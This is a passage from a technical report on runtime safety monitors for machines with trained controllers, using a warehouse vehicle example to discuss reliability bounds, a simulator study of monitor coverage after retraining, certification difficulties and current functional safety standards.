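P_B2 is the probability that the monitor can ever intervene needlessly, F_N is how often it does so if it can, and M₂ again covers shared mechanisms. Engineers can weight the two bounds by how serious an accident and a needless intervention would be. Where a needless intervention has serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P_B2 might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. If engineers can show through realistic tests that F_N is around 10⁻³, a P_B2 of about 10⁻³ could be enough.

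The vehicle's scanner is not perfect at avoiding needless braking, because it brakes as early for pallets as for people. P_B2 is therefore 1, and the engineers have to measure how often the scanner brakes needlessly. In an aisle, needless braking only delays the vehicle.

A monitor's needless intervention endangered American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. The Airbus A300 had stalled several times and was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. As its designers had specified, the monitoring equipment rejected such rates as implausible, attributed them to a faulty data bus and reset the bus. This blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while as they tried to recover the aircraft.

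A low probability of imperfection would not have helped, because the mistake was in the choice of what to monitor. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a rule may match the real danger well in some situations and badly in others. Engineers therefore have to estimate how reliably the rule matches the danger, separately from the probability that the monitor carries out the rule perfectly. The warehouse vehicle's monitor, for example, could carry out its rule perfectly and still miss a load that juts out above the scanner's beam.

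Suppressing false alarms can create a weakness shared by the controller and its monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. The computer in use calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, but it meant the monitor worked only if the aircraft first detected that the controllers had failed. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

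### When a monitor is too complex to be perfect

If a monitor has missed even one dangerous error that it should have caught, P_B1 is 1 and the bound on the accident rate is no better than F_A, the rate without a monitor. This applies to the runway monitors that let through about half of the network's errors, and probably to any monitor that depends on a trained classifier. Such a monitor may still prevent most accidents, but to prove it, engineers need the covariance or a direct test of the controller and monitor together.

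Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement. They call a monitor quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most ε, a value so small that nobody should expect a failure during the system's life. If p_B is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, then

P(accident) ≤ ε · (1 − p_B) + p_A · p_B

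The first term covers a quasi-perfect monitor, which fails with probability at most ε whatever the controller does. The second covers any other monitor, which is again assumed to fail whenever the controller does. Setting ε to zero gives Littlewood and Rushby's formula.

A reactor that faces about two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of no failure if ε is 10⁻⁴. If people stepped in front of the warehouse vehicle once an hour for 20 years, it would face about 175,000 demands, and ε would have to be about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for the same chance of no failure.

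The advantage of quasi-perfection is that testing can support it. A long series of tests without a failure may mean that a monitor is perfect, or only that it fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues found that, under weak starting assumptions, no number of successful tests makes a large difference to the claim of perfection. Quasi-perfection includes both explanations. Their illustrative calculations, with ε at 10⁻⁶ and p_A below 10⁻⁴, give these bounds on the system's failure probability, each with at least 85% confidence:

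| Assumed minimum chance of perfection | Tests without failure | Bound from perfection | Bound from quasi-perfection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | 100,000 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 22% | 10 million | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 100,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 10 million | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The 22% is loosely based on an old experiment in which 6 of 27 separately written programs passed extensive testing without a failure. Quasi-perfection mainly helps once the number of tests exceeds 1/ε, which for the warehouse vehicle means more than 17 million tests.

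The results also depend heavily on what the assessor is willing to assert. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻², with ε at 10⁻⁷, the average failure probability could be as high as 5%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 10⁻³ and p_B at most 10⁻¹, the maximum drops to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors facing legal consequences would commit to even these few numbers. Zhao and colleagues replied that an assessor who can't do so should refuse to make the claim.

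Quasi-perfection therefore helps a simple monitor that might have a rare flaw. It does nothing for a monitor that misses one error in 20.

### A safer controller with a less effective monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to test whether a monitor's coverage can be measured once and reused for each new version of the controller. With 90% coverage, for example, one would multiply the remaining 10% by the rate at which each new version creates hazards.

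The controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. The monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked objects with a simulated lidar, estimated their relative speed, and braked if an object came within the car's braking distance.

Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and had each version drive the same 2,400 trips. The trips combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each trip first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived.

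They then replayed the recorded trip with the monitor running. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, and any earlier alarm counted as false. Without this restriction, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car and kept it from ever reaching the situation in which it had crashed. Monitor coverage was the share of the original crashes that the monitor prevented.

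In the table, each cell gives the crashes per kilometre without the monitor, the crashes per kilometre with it, and the coverage in brackets:

| Version | Normal traffic | More pedestrians | More vehicles | More of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 0.95 → 0.228 (76%) | 0.95 → 0.257 (73%) | 0.96 → 0.278 (71%) | 0.97 → 0.262 (73%) |
| C2 | 0.50 → 0.120 (76%) | 0.48 → 0.130 (73%) | 0.69 → 0.173 (75%) | 0.74 → 0.192 (74%) |
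| C3 | 0.66 → 0.205 (69%) | 0.68 → 0.204 (70%) | 0.76 → 0.220 (71%) | 0.79 → 0.237 (70%) |
| C4 | 0.54 → 0.151 (72%) | 0.64 → 0.218 (66%) | 0.79 → 0.213 (73%) | 0.80 → 0.240 (70%) |
| C5 | 0.29 → 0.125 (57%) | 0.32 → 0.147 (54%) | 0.51 → 0.204 (60%) | 0.55 → 0.220 (60%) |

C5 was the safest controller by itself, but with the monitor, the car crashed more often under C5 than under C2 at every level of traffic. With extra vehicles, the car had 26% fewer crashes under C5 than under C2 without the monitor, but 18% more with it.

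Splitting the crashes by whether the monitor prevented them helps explain this. In normal traffic, C2 caused 0.38 crashes per kilometre that the monitor prevented and 0.12 that it didn't, compared with 0.165 and 0.125 for C5. The extra training more than halved the crashes that the monitor could prevent anyway and left the others about as frequent.

Averaged over the four traffic levels, the car with C5 and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Combining C5's own crash rate with the coverage measured for C2 would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low. Lower coverage doesn't always make the car more dangerous, though. Coverage also fell between C1 and C5, but the car became safer at all four traffic levels because the controller had improved so much.

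With 600 trips per traffic level, chance could explain the 4% difference between C2 and C5 in normal traffic, but it is much less likely to explain the drop in coverage from 76% to 57%. All five versions drove very badly by real-car standards, and Terrosi and colleagues stress that their numbers don't apply to real vehicles. They present the experiment as proof that the effect can happen, without claiming that it is common.

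The replay method also favours the monitor, since false alarms could not cause accidents. The monitor gave false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, which at ten steps a second averages one every 10 to 25 seconds. On a real road, some of these would lead to hard braking, and the car could be hit from behind. A controller might also learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely if the monitor didn't interrupt them.

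Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller. They also ask whether training a controller on the monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further. It plausibly would, because the monitor raises alarms only for dangers it can already detect.

### A bound that holds for any controller

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable result under stricter conditions in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint with proofs but no experiments. Their monitor computes the whole set of commands it would admit before it checks the controller's proposal. If the proposal is in the set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. The set is sound if every command in it keeps the machine safe and leaves the fallback able to take over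 later.

The controller can cause the machine to carry out an unsafe command only if the admitted set contains one. Conversely, if the set does contain one, some controller might choose it. The probability of an unsafe command under the worst possible controller therefore equals the probability that the set is unsound. Wan and colleagues extend this to a whole period of operation:

P(safety violation) ≤ Γ + Σ ε_t + η

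Γ is the probability that the machine's true state ever lies outside the monitor's range of possible states. ε_t is the probability that the monitor miscalculates the set at step t (this ε is unrelated to quasi-perfection). η is the remaining risk that the safety analysis of the machine and its fallback is wrong. No term depends on the controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it, even during operation, without changing the bound, and a worse controller only causes more interventions.

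The vehicle's speed limit from the earlier example, 2.71 m/s with 3 m of free space, can work this way. If the scanner may be wrong by up to 10 cm, the monitor has to use 2.9 m in its calculation and lower the limit to 2.66 m/s. Any speed below this new limit is then safe for every true distance within the scanner's error range.

The sum over ε_t can become large even if each error is very unlikely. At 30 decisions a second, an error probability of 10⁻⁹ per decision adds up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, too high even for PL a. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation with no random element, for which ε_t is zero. The remaining statistical risk is in Γ, which engineers have to control for the whole period at once.

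The bound also requires the following:

- The controller has no other way to reach the motors or brakes.
- The controller can't weaken the check. For example, the monitor must not skip a calculation because the network reports high confidence.
- The safety analysis is correct except with probability η, which includes the model of the machine and the fallback.
- The range of possible states is reliable however the controller drives. If engineers measured the scanner's errors only on routes that the old network chose, the range might not hold for a new network that drives elsewhere.

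The last condition is easy to overlook because even a monitor with no trained parts can depend on data from the old controller's driving. The proof also assumes a single monitor on the path to the motors and brakes, so several monitors on separate paths would need a new calculation.

Checking each proposed command separately is not enough. Suppose a monitor wrongly admits 5% of unsafe commands, and a planner whose first proposal it rejects tries again. If the planner proposes ten unsafe commands and the errors are independent, the monitor admits at least one with a probability of

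1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

With 50 attempts, the probability is 92%. If the monitor makes the same error for every candidate, retrying adds no risk. In the worst case, no two errors coincide, and ten attempts bring the probability to 50%. Ordinary retries create this risk even if the planner isn't trying to defeat the monitor. With a sound speed limit, the number of attempts makes no difference, because the monitor compares every proposal with the same limit.

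Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can do with incomplete information. Suppose driving on is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, and the sensor data look similar in both. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the monitor's probability of admitting an unsafe command in the dangerous situation and β its probability of refusing to let the vehicle drive on in the safe one. δ measures how well the data distinguish the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the data always tell them apart.

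A clear aisle and an aisle with a load jutting out above the scanner's beam produce the same data, so δ is 0. If the monitor may admit an unsafe command in at most 1% of cases with such a load, it has to stop the vehicle in at least 99% of cases when the aisle is clear. A better algorithm working on the same data can't reduce these stops. Even with another sensor that raises δ to 0.9, the monitor could still have to stop the vehicle in 9% of cases when the aisle is clear. The warehouse could instead ban protruding loads, or the vehicle could use only commands that are safe in both situations.

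### A correct rule for a machine that has changed

The speed limit depends on the brakes. If wear or a heavy load reduces braking to 1.0 m/s², the highest safe speed with 3 m of free space is 2.26 m/s, but the monitor still admits 2.71 m/s. The admitted set is therefore no longer sound, even though the network is unchanged and the monitor's program has no fault.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, studied such changes in simulation. A vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, with a shield correcting the commands of a trained controller. The shield required the distance to each obstacle to exceed the braking distance,

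m · v² / (2F_b)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F_b its greatest braking force. The controllers trained with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, in the simulation's units. Stolz and colleagues then varied the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5, the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and the accelerating force over the same range as the braking force. They tested five controllers in 100 runs for each setting.

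With the old values in the shield, the vehicle collided mainly when the braking force was low or the mass high. At a braking force of 0.5, it needed four times the braking distance that the shield allowed for. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions at all tested settings without retraining the controllers. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often. Retraining or briefly fine-tuning the controllers improved their performance at high accelerating forces but otherwise made little difference.

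The shield received the exact new values, and the simulation contained no disturbances. Stolz and colleagues' method updates the shield automatically when another engineering model of the machine records a change. This suits a redesign with new brakes, but unmeasured wear doesn't appear in any model. To account for wear, the engineers would need either the stopping-distance measurements described earlier or a speed limit calculated for the worst brakes and heaviest load they permit.

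### Why the results are compatible

Terrosi and colleagues found that coverage fell after retraining, while Wan and colleagues prove a bound that retraining can't change. Both can be right because coverage, like the detection rates discussed earlier, is a weighted average over different kinds of situation, and retraining changes the weights. Suppose a monitor averts 90% of collisions with objects straight ahead and 30% of collisions with crossing traffic (invented figures). If 80% of a controller's dangerous situations involve objects ahead and the rest involve crossing traffic, coverage is 78%. If the controller is retrained and handles objects ahead much better, they might make up only 45% of its dangerous situations, and the same monitor's coverage would drop to 57%.

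If the monitor averts every dangerous situation, coverage is 100% whatever the weights are. Wan and colleagues' conditions require this, apart from the small risks in their bound, but the monitor in the driving simulation missed between 24% and 46% of the crashes. Outdated brake values don't change the weights, but they lower the share of each kind of dangerous situation that the monitor averts, even if nobody retrains the controller.

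Littlewood and Rushby's bound holds in both cases, because it assumes that an imperfect monitor averts nothing. For the monitor in the driving simulation, the bound would guarantee only that the car crashes no more often than it would without a monitor, which was true with all five controllers. For a monitor that is probably perfect, the bound still applies after retraining, but the engineers need a new value for the controller's failure rate. They must also reassess P_B when the machine changes, because a monitor that was perfect before the brakes wore down may not be perfect afterwards.

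Some vehicles need more than one of these arguments. Suppose the warehouse vehicle uses the scanner's speed limit to avoid hitting anything, and a camera with a trained person detector to slow down when it passes people closely. After retraining the driving network, the engineers can keep the claim about collisions if the speed limit meets Wan and colleagues' conditions. They still have to measure how often the scanner intervenes (the demand rate), because its hardware tests depend on it. They also have to test the person detector again with the new network to support the claim about passing people slowly.

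## Why is an incompletely specified monitor hard to certify?

Before the warehouse vehicle goes into service, an independent assessor has to judge whether its monitors are good enough. This is routine for the scanner's braking rule, but much harder for a monitor that decides whether to trust the camera's person detector, because most of the usual evidence is missing.

### What an assessor needs

An assessor normally relies on four things:

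- a complete requirement, covering every situation in which the monitor has to act
- a trace from the requirement through the design to the code, so that a reviewer can find the lines that fulfil it and question any lines that fulfil nothing
- tests that engineers derive from the requirement and not from the finished program
- a known right answer for each test

Delseny and colleagues describe this pattern for cars, trains and aircraft, with differences in detail. How much of it still applies depends on the kind of monitor.

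At 2 m/s, the scanner must command braking when the measured distance falls to 1.4 m plus a margin. This rule is precise, so a tester can feed in distances just above and just below the limit and know the correct response to each. But injury depends on the real distance, and dust or very dark clothing might affect the measurement. The requirement is therefore complete only if it also states which objects the scanner detects, under which conditions and how reliably. Engineers can at least check that statement with test objects and a tape measure.

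Suppose a monitor gives each camera image an unfamiliarity score between 0 and 1 and rejects the detector's output above 0.7. The code is a single comparison, so a reviewer can quickly trace it to the 0.7 threshold. But the reviewer can't trace the threshold to a hazard analysis that justifies 0.7 instead of 0.6, because the developers chose it for catching many errors on their test images without too many false alarms. The assessor also can't determine whether an image of a worker carrying a mattress should count as unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues accept that engineers often can't derive such thresholds from a formal specification. They recommend calibrating them through tests near known failures, but stress that this provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

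A learned monitor has a different gap, between its training data and its weights. Vardal and colleagues, who trained a monitor for a road-sign classifier, want engineers to derive the accuracy limits for normal driving, reduced speed and stopping from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle. The assessor can then trace a hazard to the labels on the training images, but not to the weights that training produces from them.

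| What the assessor needs | Precise rule, uncertain sensing | Tuned threshold | Learned monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete requirement | For the measured value, but not for every real scene | No agreed meaning of "unfamiliar" | Partly replaced by training images |
| Trace to the implementation | Yes | From threshold to code, but not from hazard to threshold | Ends at the training data |
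| Tests derived from the requirement | Yes, with extra tests of the sensor | Only for the comparison | Only samples of possible images |
| Known right answer | Yes, by measurement | Only for whether the detector was wrong, not for "unfamiliar" | On labelled images, but not in service |

The missing requirement is hard to write down. Delseny and colleagues try to do so for a pedestrian detector. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" is closer to what the engineers mean, but it is defined as "human", and no further definition gives something a program can look up in an array of pixels. All definitions outside mathematics have this weakness, but it matters more here because the gap between the concept and the available data is so large.

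Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification, and must therefore be correct, complete and consistent like any other requirement. This gives the assessor something to examine, but 100,000 images are much harder to review than 100 sentences. The images may also contain requirements nobody intended. For example, if everyone in them wears a reflective vest, the data in effect define a person as somebody wearing one.

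### Correct software and an unsafe aircraft

Even a complete software requirement would not solve the problem, as the Airbus A340 fuel emergency of 2005 illustrates. According to the British air accident investigators' *Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (AAIB, 2007), the automatic transfer of fuel between tanks stopped at 19:34, about three hours after take-off from Hong Kong. Each engine could then draw only on its own inner tank. The cockpit display still showed the total quantity of fuel, which was enough to reach London.

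Almost eight hours later, engine 1 ran out of fuel. Engine 4 began to lose power a few minutes afterwards but recovered when the pilots opened the valves that let engines draw on other tanks. The aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

The warning computers disregarded the backup low-fuel signal, as they were designed to. In bench tests after the flight, investigators found no faults in the warning computers, the two fuel control computers or the units that produced the backup signal.

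Routine checks had not helped either. Fault messages from the control computers were common because two processes inside each computer ran on unsynchronised clocks and often disagreed. Maintenance staff reset the computer, ran its built-in test, and released the aircraft if the test passed. The crew had successfully reset both computers before leaving Hong Kong.

Littlewood and Rushby draw the general lesson from the incident that software requirements mostly describe tasks, such as moving fuel or choosing the healthier of two computers. Critical software usually performs these tasks correctly, and the mistakes are often in the requirements. Some dangers also become visible only at the level of the whole aircraft. A monitor that compared the warning computers with their own requirements would have found no violation during those eight hours.

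Littlewood and Rushby therefore want monitors to check claims from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. They suggest monitoring fuel distribution on the A340, which would be the subject of such a claim because it has to stay acceptable throughout the flight, whichever computer is in charge. On the warehouse vehicle, a monitor of software requirements might confirm that the network issues 30 commands a second and that each is within the permitted range, but the vehicle could meet both requirements and still drive into someone. A monitor of the corresponding safety claim would check that the vehicle can always stop before it reaches the nearest object.

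A weak point in Littlewood and Rushby's argument is their assumption, made after the incident, that a safety case for the fuel system would surely have mentioned fuel distribution. The AAIB found that European rules for large aeroplanes did not even require an independent low-fuel warning, although the rules for small aeroplanes and helicopters did. People can overlook a hazard when they write safety claims, just as they can when they write software requirements. A monitor based on the safety case protects only against a controller that breaks one of the case's claims, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the case leaves out.

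### What developers report

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at five companies, which dealt with telecommunications, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and the optimisation of neural networks for small devices. The other two were academics with industry experience. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups. One group, unclear design domains, concerned only training data. The other five concerned monitors:

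| Group of challenges | What interviewees reported |
| --- | --- |
| Lack of explainability | They see only the model's inputs and outputs and have no list of the ways it can fail |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | They don't know which measure to check, where to set the limit or what a confidence score means for correctness |
| Missing guidelines for data selection | They have no measure of variety, so they can't tell which new situations a monitor should record for retraining |
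| Overhead | Monitors need scarce memory and computing time, and can suppress correct detections |
| Unsuitable safety standards | The standards concentrate on the development process, and the safety case ends up depending on the monitor alone |

Runtime checks are hard to certify largely because there is no list of possible failures. An engineer who knows that a relay can weld shut knows what to test. A functional safety manager in the study considered confidence important but asked what could go wrong.

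Some information about a network is missing for commercial reasons. One interviewee's team could not look inside a network because the supplier kept the details secret. That rules out any monitor that reads the network's internal values, and a different contract would help more than a better algorithm. Heyn and colleagues therefore advise against restrictive intellectual property protection.

A developer of sensor and perception functions objected that "safety is now moved from the model to the monitor", and argued that the two should provide safety together. Heyn and colleagues report that interviewees shared this objection, but they quote only this developer. The safety manager added that when an ungraded model and a graded monitor share a computer, engineers have to protect the monitor's memory and communication from the model.

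Moving the safety requirement to the monitor makes sense for the scanner. But if the monitor is also a trained network, this only moves the problem of the missing specification from one network to another. The objection also fits the earlier bound on the accident rate, which includes the controller's own error rate as a factor.

Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which might allow lighter monitors that interfere less. But a safety requirement on the model leads to requirements on its training data, and six of the ten interviewees said they lacked criteria for the variety or completeness of data. The sample was small and company contacts helped select it, so the study can identify problems but can't measure how common they are.

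### Generating the monitor from a formal property

Engineers can avoid programming mistakes by having a tool generate the monitor from a mathematical statement of the requirement. For example, the vehicle's brakes must engage within 0.2 s whenever an object is closer than the stopping distance. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this becomes

G (near → F≤0.2 s brake)

where G means "at every moment" and F≤0.2 s means "at some moment within the next 0.2 s". The tool turns the formula into a small program:

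1. Wait until "near" becomes true.
2. Start a clock.
3. If "brake" becomes true within 0.2 s, go back to waiting.
4. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

Littlewood and Rushby point to existing methods that generate such monitors automatically and can prove them correct. The assessor can then trace the requirement to the code with little extra work, and the formula determines the right answer for every recorded sequence of events.

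This monitor raises its alarm only after the brakes have missed their deadline. If the alarm triggers a second way of braking, the trigger distance has to allow for that delay. The same is true when equipment is tested at the moment it is needed.

Zheng and colleagues note that some properties can't be monitored. Such properties may depend on hidden physical states or on the future, or take too long to evaluate. One example is the requirement that a vehicle will eventually move again after every stop. However long the vehicle has stood still, it might move later, so no recording can prove a violation. Adding a 60-second deadline makes the requirement possible to check. Engineers also have to define what the monitor can observe, how much history it keeps and how it treats uncertain measurements.

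A larger problem is that the proof shows only that the code implements the formula, not that the monitor's inputs are accurate. A tool could generate a provably correct monitor from the rule "whenever a person is close, the vehicle drives slowly". But "person" would mean whatever the trained detector reports, so the monitor would not respond to a person the detector missed. On American Airlines Flight 903, the monitoring equipment treated real roll rates as a sign of a faulty data bus, and a monitor generated from that equipment's rule would have made the same error.

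Zheng and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models could translate written requirements into candidate monitoring rules if independent tools check the results. A checker can confirm that a monitor matches its formula, but it is harder to check that the formula captures what the engineers meant, because a generated formula can be free of contradictions and still express the wrong requirement.

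### Monitoring only what engineers can specify

The designers can also monitor only the part of the hazard that they can describe exactly, instead of trying to specify "person". The scanner does this by reacting to any object in the plane of its beam. The assessor then gets nearly everything on the list, though some uncertainty about the sensor remains.

The part of the hazard that the scanner doesn't cover still has to be addressed. To take invented figures, suppose the network would create 100 dangerous situations a year. In 90 of them an object stands in the scanner's plane, in six a load juts out above that plane, and in four the vehicle passes a person too fast without touching them. Even a perfectly reliable scanner would avert only the first 90, and a reader who sees only its performance level might not realise that the other ten exist.

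The operator can deal with some of these situations without a monitor. A site rule can ban protruding loads, and a general speed limit of 1 m/s would remove the need to recognise people when passing them. But at that speed the vehicle takes 100 seconds to travel a 100 m aisle, compared with 33 seconds at 3 m/s. Whether this is acceptable is both a business and a technical decision.

Sometimes the part that engineers can specify is too small to be useful. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor for the data bus on Flight 903, given the information available to the monitor. They conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution and that the designers should have considered a fault-tolerant bus or data checksums.

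### A statistical requirement

Where no exact rule exists, developers can set a maximum failure rate instead. For the vehicle, they might require that the detector and its monitor together miss at most one person in 1,000 in lit aisles, at speeds up to 3 m/s. An assessor can test this without a definition of "person", as long as people can label the test encounters reliably.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes to certify such a limit, δ, before deployment and then use it at runtime. If conditions move outside the range that the certificate covers, for instance in extreme weather, a monitor triggers a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. The developers can calculate the number of tests in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average may differ from the true one. If all tests succeed, a confidence of 1 − α requires

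n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

tests. For tests that all succeed, a direct calculation from the probability of seeing no failure gives a much smaller number:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − δ) ≈ ln(1/α) / δ

At 99% confidence, the two formulas give:

| Failure limit δ | Tests with Hoeffding's inequality | Tests with the direct calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
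| 1 in a billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

The last row uses the limit and confidence level that *Bounding the Black Box* gives as an example. At 30 independent images a second, the direct calculation requires about five years of testing, and Hoeffding's inequality requires more than two billion. Calculating the amount of testing in advance is useful, but here it mainly shows that nobody can do that much. A limit of one in 1,000 is realistic, and it may be enough if the scanner still prevents collisions.

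Delseny and colleagues calculate that developers who relied only on training errors and a bound from learning theory would need around 10¹⁵ training examples for a fairly small network and a margin of 10⁻⁵. They call this approach theoretically correct but practically intractable.

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble what the vehicle will encounter. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow, a question with no general answer. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can show a sample is representative without knowing how often each condition occurs in service.

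Developers can reduce this problem by setting a separate requirement for each combination of conditions, but the number of tests grows quickly. Five light levels, four floor surfaces and three kinds of clothing make 60 combinations. If the monitor has to catch 99% of the detector's errors in each, testing it requires 17,940 independent errors instead of the 299 calculated earlier, and about 18 million labelled images instead of 300,000.

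The vehicle also has to detect when it leaves the tested conditions. A light sensor can do this for brightness and a speed sensor for speed. For a condition such as "surroundings like those in the test images", the developers need another unfamiliarity threshold, and the assessor has the same problem with that threshold as with the first.

### Arguing through a safety case

A safety case breaks a claim about the whole machine into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. It can therefore combine an exact rule for one part of the hazard with statistics for another. For the warehouse vehicle, part of it might look like this:

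| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle stops before any object in the scanner's plane | Verified rule and braking tests with a full load | Whether worn brakes still stop it in time |
| In lit aisles, the detector and monitor overlook at most one person in 1,000 | 4,603 independent encounters without a miss | Whether the encounters resemble those in service |
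| The vehicle detects when the light is too weak | Tests of the light sensor | Whether light is the only condition that matters |
| In weak light, it drives at no more than 1 m/s | Verified speed limit | Whether passing people at 1 m/s is safe enough |

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a worked example called SMIRK, an automotive system in which Borg and colleagues combined a structured safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. When the monitor finds an input outside the expected range, it can trigger a safety response, so that an unreliable output doesn't directly control the car. Part of the safety case therefore relies on the monitor, and the evidence for that part can be no better than the monitor's ability to recognise inputs on which the network fails. The benchmarks discussed earlier give little reason to assume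 it has this ability.

A safety case can show that a specification is missing, but it can't supply one. The assessor still has to judge whether 4,603 encounters in one warehouse are good evidence for another, and two competent assessors may disagree. A tidy diagram can also make a weak claim look as well supported as the verified rule beside it.

Monitors don't necessarily help the assessor to weigh the evidence. According to *CUBICS* (2026), they typically report only whether a condition holds, with no estimate of how likely a failure is. The condition itself may also be uncertain. For example, suppose the vehicle's sensors indicate a 30% chance that an aisle counts as dark, and the detector misses 5% of people in dark aisles and 0.1% in lit ones. The estimated miss rate is then

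0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.1% ≈ 1.6%

which is 16 times the permitted rate. A monitor that merely chose the likelier condition would report a lit aisle and let the vehicle continue at full speed.

Retraining a component can invalidate part of the case. Zheng and colleagues describe each component by a contract, which lists the conditions the component assumes and the properties its output should have. If a retrained component meets the same contract, and its outputs keep their meaning for the rest of the system, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again. This works only if the contract covers everything the other parts depend on. In the driving simulation described earlier, retraining made the controller crash less often by itself but more often with its monitor. The retrained controller would still have met a contract that limited only its crash rate without the monitor. The contract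 would also have to limit the kinds of error that the monitor tends to miss.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for continued monitoring in service, with a record of every violation that would invalidate the safety case. On the warehouse vehicle, the scanner could record objects that the camera system failed to report. If both missed a person, neither would record the failure. To find such cases, the operator needs reports from workers and must pay people to label a random sample of the recordings, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

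## What do standards and law require today?

At the end of 2026, standards and law offer little to an assessor who can't find a complete specification for the vehicle's person detector and needs a substitute. The machinery standards hardly mention learned components, and European law will make outside assessment compulsory for some of these components before the detailed requirements exist.

### AI in the functional safety standards

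DGUV notes that the software clause of ISO 13849-1:2023 contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The clause describes the conventional process from requirements to tested code. Developers can follow this process for the program that runs a network, but not for the network's weights. The standard therefore doesn't forbid a learned monitor, but it gives no method for grading the monitor's decisions.

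The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 lists artificial intelligence in a table of software design techniques, but only for fault correction, where a program uses AI to work out how to respond to faults during operation. The table makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and marks the technique as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers who use it anyway have to justify the choice and agree it with the assessor. Because the entry covers only fault correction, it doesn't ban AI in general, and it gives an assessor little help with a network that detects people.

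ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, confirms that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a trained detector that slows the vehicle near people
- a conventional safety function that makes AI-controlled equipment safe, such as the scanner and brakes around the driving network
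- AI as a tool for developing safety functions, such as a language model that drafts monitoring rules

The report's chapter on control measures for AI-controlled equipment includes a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits. It also covers ways of detecting when to switch away from the AI component. A conventional monitor is therefore a recognised measure, but engineers still have to design and grade the scanner under the existing standards and show that its limits prevent the injury in question.

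When AI is part of the safety function, how hard it is to show compliance with functional safety requirements depends largely on how well people understand the relationship the model represents. For example, if a small trained model estimates braking distance from speed and load, engineers can check it against well-known physics over the whole permitted range. They have no comparable theory of which arrangements of pixels show a person. ISO/IEC considers compliance hard to demonstrate in such cases because of problems including the lack of a specification in advance and limited test coverage.

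The report also warns against continuous learning in service, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested. But as a technical report it only provides information, so a manufacturer can't claim compliance with it.

### The draft specifications

ISO and IEC are developing the report into TS 22440, a series of technical specifications that will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for Part 1, describes requirements for processes, methods and architectures covering the same three uses. Manufacturers are to apply these requirements together with the existing functional safety standards, so a learned monitor would still need its hardware graded under ISO 13849-1 or a similar standard.

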